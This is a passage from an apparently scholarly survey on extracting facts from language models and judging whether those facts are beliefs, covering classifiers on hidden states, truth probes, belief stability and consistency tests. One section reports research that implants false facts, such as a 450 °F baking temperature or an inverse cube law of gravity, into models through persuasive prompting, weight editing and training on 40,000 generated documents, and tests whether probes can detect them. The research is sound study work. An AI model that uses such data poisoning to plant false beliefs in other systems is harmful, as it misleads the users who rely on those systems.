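The three outward scores are the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The inward score comes from a classifier that uses the model's hidden state for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

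The table shows scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
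| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The classifier orders all eight correctly, which gives a perfect K, although Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But K measures only the ranking, not the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5, so a program that kept only answers above 0.5 would store nothing.

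Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on four relations. In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the classifier gave a higher average K than the best outward score, which was always P(True). The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, even though the model had never generated the reference answer. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions for which no sampled answer was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking would put the correct answer first 20% of the time for a question with only four distinct wrong answers.

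The result also depends on which outward scores are used. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question to limit the cost of the study, so an answer missing from 1,000 samples might have appeared under another wording or after the model had reasoned at length. The classifier also had the advantage of training on labelled answers. The gap therefore shows that hidden states contain information these three scores miss, but it does not show that questioning could never retrieve that information.

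Someone building a knowledge base would also need a source of candidate answers, because the classifier can recognise "Volvo Buses" only if something else proposes it. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but someone looking for an unknown fact has no reference answer to add. The classifier could still help choose between conflicting answers from a crawl or check candidates from another source.

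### A constant guess in the July 2026 pilot

*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to turn such readings into a checked knowledge graph. The unreviewed pilot covers six relations and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each relation, the pilot estimated linear formulas from 2,000 known pairs and tested them on 250 other subjects. The formulas produced a vector, and a program listed which of 16,648 candidate entities had the closest vectors.

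| Relation | Correct answer first | Among the top ten | Top ten without a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 65.2% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| Continent | 37.2% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Citizenship | 39.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Capital | 16.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% |

The baseline in the last column uses the subject's own hidden state. It is weak for native languages because the entities closest to a person are unlikely to be languages. The top-ten score for this relation needs to be compared with the score from a fixed list of the ten most common languages, which the pilot does not report.

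The pilot then added a gate, a program that accepted a proposed triple only if other facts in an existing knowledge graph supported it through at least two independent routes. The gate could not use the relation under test, so it could not look up the answer. It accepted 55 native-language triples, all correct, and none of the 72 triples that the formulas proposed about 12 invented entities.

A later control proposed "French" as every person's native language. The same gate accepted 63 of these triples, of which 56 (88.9%) were correct. When "United States" was proposed as everyone's citizenship, the gate accepted 86 triples, of which 66.3% were correct. The guesses used no hidden states, so the gate must have selected people with enough French or American connections that the guesses were likely to be right. The 55 correct triples were therefore weak evidence that the formula had read anyone's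 language from the model. With these controls in place, none of the six relations met the standard set before the test.

Despite the control result, the formulas may still extract some information from the hidden states. The pilot next excluded the most common objects and applied the formulas to 62,000 subjects, which produced 696 accepted triples. Using the wrong subjects' hidden states produced 32, and using random directions produced one. Of 400 triples sampled for checking against outside sources, 107 concerned facts those sources covered, and 90.7% of these were correct. Outside sources could not confirm or refute the other 293, which were mostly about obscure entities.

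## Deciding whether an extracted fact is a belief

GPT-4o-mini invented a wife for the cartoonist Jorge Cham, and the program that built GPTKB stored the claim as a triple. The model may name the same woman whenever someone asks about Cham's marriage, and use the claim in other answers about him. Or it may have named her only once, in response to a prompt requesting many triples at once. The triple is false either way, but it would make sense to say that the model believes it only in the first case.

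For testing purposes, a belief is an answer that is stable across wordings and contexts, is consistent with the model's other answers, and influences them. Whether language models have beliefs in a fuller sense is disputed. Philosophers also disagree about what separates belief from knowledge.

### Five definitions of knowledge

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophical accounts of knowledge as conditions for a language model to know something. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each account.

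| A model knows a fact if the fact is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True, and believed along with everything that follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| True, believed and justified | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| In the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True, and believed only because the model aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Believed, and a source of correct predictions on relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

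Fierro and colleagues count a statement as believed if the model gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. Tests like LAMA check little more than this and whether the statement is true. The first definition also requires the model to believe every consequence of the statement and nothing that contradicts it. Nobody can check every consequence, so testers have to sample them. The survey didn't explain this requirement, and Fierro and colleagues suggest that some philosophers may have rejected the definition because it seemed too weak.

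Fierro and colleagues use the example that platypuses are mammals. Llama 3 8B agreed with this statement and also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. They conclude that the model does not know the fact by the first definition, but does by the second, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also meets the fifth definition, which tolerates exceptions. The model's answers contradict each other only if "no" means that no mammal lays eggs. Many people would give the same answer and mean only that mammals generally don't.

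When asked whether language models currently know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups accepted that such models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. With people, a researcher can offer bets and infer beliefs from their choices, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect and change its hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

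- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence.** It gives equivalent sentences the same value and a sentence and its negation opposite values. It also works for combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output, so changing it changes the answers in the expected way.

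Researchers often look for such a representation with a truth probe, a classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". On negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negations. The probes had therefore learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

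Even with negations added, a probe could be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, instead of truth, because both largely coincide with truth on the settled facts available for training. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want evidence on all four criteria together.

Their criteria apply to internal representations, so a GPTKB triple can meet them only by analogy.

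| Requirement | What GPTKB shows about a triple |
|---|---|
| The model generated it | True of every triple, apart from changes made in consolidation |
| Accuracy | Estimated from samples for the whole knowledge base, unknown for most individual triples |
| Coherence | Not checked during the crawl; later checks found missing inverses and conflicting values |
| Uniformity | No evidence, because the crawl reads no internal representation |
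| Use | No evidence, because the crawl does not test whether the fact guides other answers |
| Justification | None recorded |

A triple therefore counts as knowledge only under the loosest reading of the "knowledge bank" definition, in which a model knows whatever it outputs. Most respondents in both groups rejected that definition. If outside sources confirm a triple, the model has stated something true, but the crawl still does not show whether the model believes it.

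### Facts that should change together

Hase, Diab and colleagues tested models for beliefs by comparing their answers across paraphrases and across statements that follow from one another. According to Fierro and colleagues, Hase's group chose to study belief because it is harder to show that a model has the justification that knowledge traditionally requires. Research on model editing uses a similar test. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to another football team, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change, because both depend on his team.

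A tester can apply the same idea without editing the model. If a model names Inter Miami as Messi's team, the tester can ask which country he works in without mentioning the club. A wrong answer is evidence against the belief only if the model can also identify the country where Inter Miami plays, so the tester has to ask about that separately.

BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) adds a memory of the model's earlier answers. A constraint solver looks for the most consistent set of answers by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which each answer and rule has a weight and the goal is to satisfy as much total weight as possible. The system then includes stored answers in later prompts.

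Suppose a model gives these answers, with its confidence as the weight:

| Answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Platypuses are mammals | 0.95 |
| Platypuses lay eggs | 0.90 |
| No mammal lays eggs | 0.80 |

The three statements cannot all be true. If the solver has to reject one, it rejects the third, that no mammal lays eggs, because doing so carries the smallest penalty. That statement is also the false one. But if the model's confidence in it had been 0.97, the solver would have marked "platypuses lay eggs" as false instead, leaving the memory consistent but wrong.

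Fierro and colleagues point out that such a memory can still contain contradictions, since it covers only a sample of the consequences. Using one also makes the model's own beliefs harder to study, because some of the consistency comes from the solver. Anyone who repairs an extracted knowledge base this way should keep the original answers alongside the repaired ones.

### Unfamiliar statements in the prompt

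*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still accepts true statements after reading others that are neither true nor false. Its framework, P-StaT, uses synthetic statements about things invented for the test, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and fictional statements from well-known stories, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

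In one study, 16 open models were asked whether each of a set of true statements was true, false or neither. They were then asked again with 100 synthetic or fictional statements placed before the question. A true statement counts as retracted if the model accepted it the first time but not the second.

In a second version, the researchers trained a truth probe to separate true statements from all others, retrained it with the synthetic or fictional statements labelled as true, and counted how many actually true statements it no longer classified as true.

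The table gives retractions as a percentage of the statements a model accepted at first, since it can retract only those. The percentages are based on counts from Dies and colleagues, who report retractions as a share of all the true statements, with a maximum of 36.3%.

| Subject | Prompt, synthetic | Prompt, fictional | Probe, synthetic | Probe, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 59.2 | 42.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
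| Uses of medicines | 65.7 | 59.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Definitions of words | 52.9 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 5.9 |

Synthetic statements caused more retractions than fictional ones in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material disrupts a model's judgements of truth more than familiar fiction does.

The size of the effect in the prompted test is less certain. Without any added statements, the models accepted only 61% of the true statements about cities and about 40% of those about medicines and words, so some of the answers they later retracted may have been closer to guesses than to beliefs. Also, no prompted test began with 100 ordinary statements, so part of the effect may come from the prompt's length or format.

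Retraining a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so a change in the probe's output does not reflect a change in the model. The 46.8% for word definitions suggests that true definitions and sentences like "Dostab is a scencer" have similar hidden states, which makes them hard for a probe to separate.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compare each belief with the model's other beliefs. They give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then less secure. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

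$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

where x is any other statement in the test that the model does not reject, and t is a threshold for belief. A probe estimates Pr(P | x) from the hidden states for the sentence "Given x, P". If a belief stays above the threshold with 880 of 1,000 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

That was the typical value for city locations across 12 models, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for uses of medicines. A model's confidence in a statement typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable ones with similar initial confidence in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

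This links a measurement of hidden states to later behaviour, which most truth probes do not do. One weakness is the threshold, which equals the lowest probability among all the statements the probe classifies as believed. The threshold can therefore be as low as one-third, and a single doubtful belief can lower it and make all the others look more stable.

### Neighbouring facts and misleading context

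A model can give the same correct answer every time and still abandon it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

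Xu and colleagues expected an answer to be more robust if the model also knew related facts, such as the rest of Viana's career. They built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight such neighbours each. If p₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

$$S = p_0 \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{1/m}$$

The product is a geometric mean, so low accuracy on even one neighbour lowers the score sharply. A model that always answers the main question correctly and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time scores 0.55, although the ordinary average for the neighbours is 0.75.

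The researchers then compared high-scoring facts with low-scoring ones, using only facts the model had answered correctly every time. Some prompts contained other speakers who gave the wrong answer or discussed a related person, and others contained misleading documents attributed to sources of varying authority. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy lost for the top and bottom 35% of facts by score.

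| Model | Speakers, high score | Speakers, low score | Documents, high score | Documents, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Facts with well-known neighbours held up better in all eight comparisons, but the difference was only about 8 to 11 points. Even in the low-scoring groups, the models kept over 70% of their accuracy. The score therefore helps predict which answers will change, but does not cleanly separate beliefs from isolated associations.

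Giving in to misleading context also does not always mean the model lacked the belief. A person might reasonably change their mind if several colleagues contradicted them about an obscure official. Asking the model to reconsider its answer restored some correct ones. When the pressure came from other speakers, this reduced the loss on Qwen3's low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%. Reasoning step by step was less reliable, and in Qwen2.5 it raised the corresponding loss from 25.7% to 31.6%.

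Someone testing an extracted triple cannot use this score directly, because computing it requires the correct answer to every question. The score would also be zero for a false belief, however stable. The tester could instead count how often the model's answers about the neighbours fit the triple, whether or not those answers are true.

### Implanted facts

With ordinary facts, a researcher rarely knows how the model learned them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, instead gave models false facts and tested how deeply the models came to believe them. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 facts, which ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three methods:

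1. **Prompting.** A persuasive instruction presents the fact as true.
2. **Editing.** AlphaEdit changes selected weights, an approach related to ROME.
3. **Training on documents.** The model trains on 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other texts consistent with the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model would use it by asking for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They tested whether the model would resist challenges by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text stating the false fact, and having another model argue against the false fact for four turns.

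Editing did poorly on most tests. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents also used the false facts, and usually kept to them when challenged, except for some of the most absurd ones. In a separate test on six facts with Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so whether the falsehoods were implanted by prompting or by training on documents, even though prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. Passing an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

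In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to detect the false ones. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts. Those they missed had been implanted by training on documents and concerned recent events, including every event after the model's original training data ended and three of the five before it.

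Even if a probe detects an implanted fact, the model may not disbelieve it. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may pick up traces of that style. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts to reduce this problem, but they don't claim to have removed it.

### Whether anything stable lies behind an answer

The document-trained models are good evidence that language models can have beliefs in a functional sense. When a model uses a false oven temperature in code, lets it affect a budget estimate and keeps to it when someone argues against it, the temperature plays much of the role that a belief plays in a person. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the objection that models only predict the next word and so cannot know or believe anything. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the network achieves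 it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans often track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model might represent truth because it helps to predict text.

This reply shows only that beliefs are possible. The cake experiment is also a poor guide to ordinary facts, because a typical GPTKB triple probably doesn't have 40,000 documents written to support it.

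On the opposing view, an answer depends on the whole prompt and does not reflect a stable state of the model. The fall from 100% to 33.8% under misleading context supports this, as does the high rate of retractions in P-StaT. Slocum and colleagues also found that a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text, so no single account of what the model believes about gravity fits both results.

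But some answers are consistently more robust than others, which would be hard to explain if they depended only on the prompt. A model's answers about neighbouring facts, tested without any misleading context, partly predict which answers will hold when such context is added. In the 2026 study by Dies and colleagues, the same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, after allowing for confidence. The correlations were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31, and the researchers caution that they may partly reflect the shared statements and method. The robustness could also come from strong word associations rather than belief. Tests of consequences help distinguish the two, because a link between "cake" and "450" would not by itself produce a higher maintenance budget.

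A third position is that some extracted facts are beliefs and others are not. Implanted news became hard to distinguish from genuine knowledge, but implanted claims about the law of gravity did not, and beliefs about cities were more stable than beliefs about medicines. However, stability varies by degree, so any line between belief and non-belief is partly a matter of choice. Herrmann and Levinstein add that if a model tracks truth differently in each subject, it may have beliefs in some sense but no single representation from which to read them.

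For knowledge extraction, the third position fits the evidence best. It also means that deciding whether models have beliefs in general would not settle whether any particular triple is a belief.

### Testing one fact

Suppose a crawl of an open model produces the triple (Alan Turing, died in, Wilmslow). GPT-3's answer was a different town, Warrington, which is a plausible alternative. A tester could take five steps, starting a new conversation for each question. The results are illustrative.

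1. **Vary the wording.** Ask where Turing died in eight ways, and put the same questions about similar people who died elsewhere. The model answers "Wilmslow" seven times for Turing and almost never for the others.
2. **Vary the context.** Put a neutral passage before the question, then a true passage about Warrington that does not mention Turing, then a list of statements about invented towns. The neutral passage shows how much any added text matters. The model keeps its answer in all but one of the trials.
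3. **Ask for consequences.** Without naming the town, ask whether it lies south or west of Manchester. Wilmslow is to the south and Warrington to the west, so the question separates the two. Check separately that the model knows where both towns are. Then set a task, such as planning a trip to places from Turing's life.
4. **Challenge the answer.** Claim that Turing died in Warrington, and see whether the model changes its answer. In another conversation, start from a false statement about Turing and correct it. A model that gives in both times may simply agree with the user, while one that never gives in may be ignoring evidence.
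5. **Compare with a truth probe.** Train it on other subjects, with negated sentences included. Apply it to "Turing died in Wilmslow", its negation and the same sentence with Warrington. Then shift the hidden states along the direction the probe uses and check whether the model's answers change.

The first four steps need only text answers, but the fifth requires access to the weights, so it cannot be applied to the commercial models behind GPTKB.

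| Result | What a tester could conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer changes with the wording | One prompt produced the triple; store it with its vote count, if at all |
| It survives rewording but not neutral text | The answer depends on the format of the question |
| It survives neutral text but not contrary claims | The model gives this answer by default, but holds it weakly |
| It stays stable, but its consequences are wrong | The model has an isolated association, provided that it knows the linking facts |
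| It passes the first four steps, but the probe disagrees | The model behaves as if it believes the fact; check the probe on similar facts |
| It fails the first four steps, but the probe agrees | The model may hold information that it does not express, or the probe may be detecting plausibility |
| It passes all five steps | The model believes the fact in the functional sense, whether or not it is true |

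A correct answer about Manchester is stronger evidence of a belief if the model could not easily have guessed it. When a question has only two options, a guess is right half the time, so the tester needs to ask several such questions. If the model fails to name Turing when asked who died in Wilmslow, that should be treated as weak evidence against the belief, because models often cannot recall a fact in reverse and many other people have died there.

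No one could run this procedure on a whole knowledge base. At 40 questions per triple, GPTKB 2.0's 38.4 million triples would require about 1.5 billion requests, more than 30 times as many as the crawl. But researchers could test a random sample, as they already do for accuracy. If 120 of 200 triples passed the first four steps, the share of the whole knowledge base that would pass would probably lie between 53% and 67%. Researchers could then report how many of the triples are true, how many the model believes, and how many are both true and believed.
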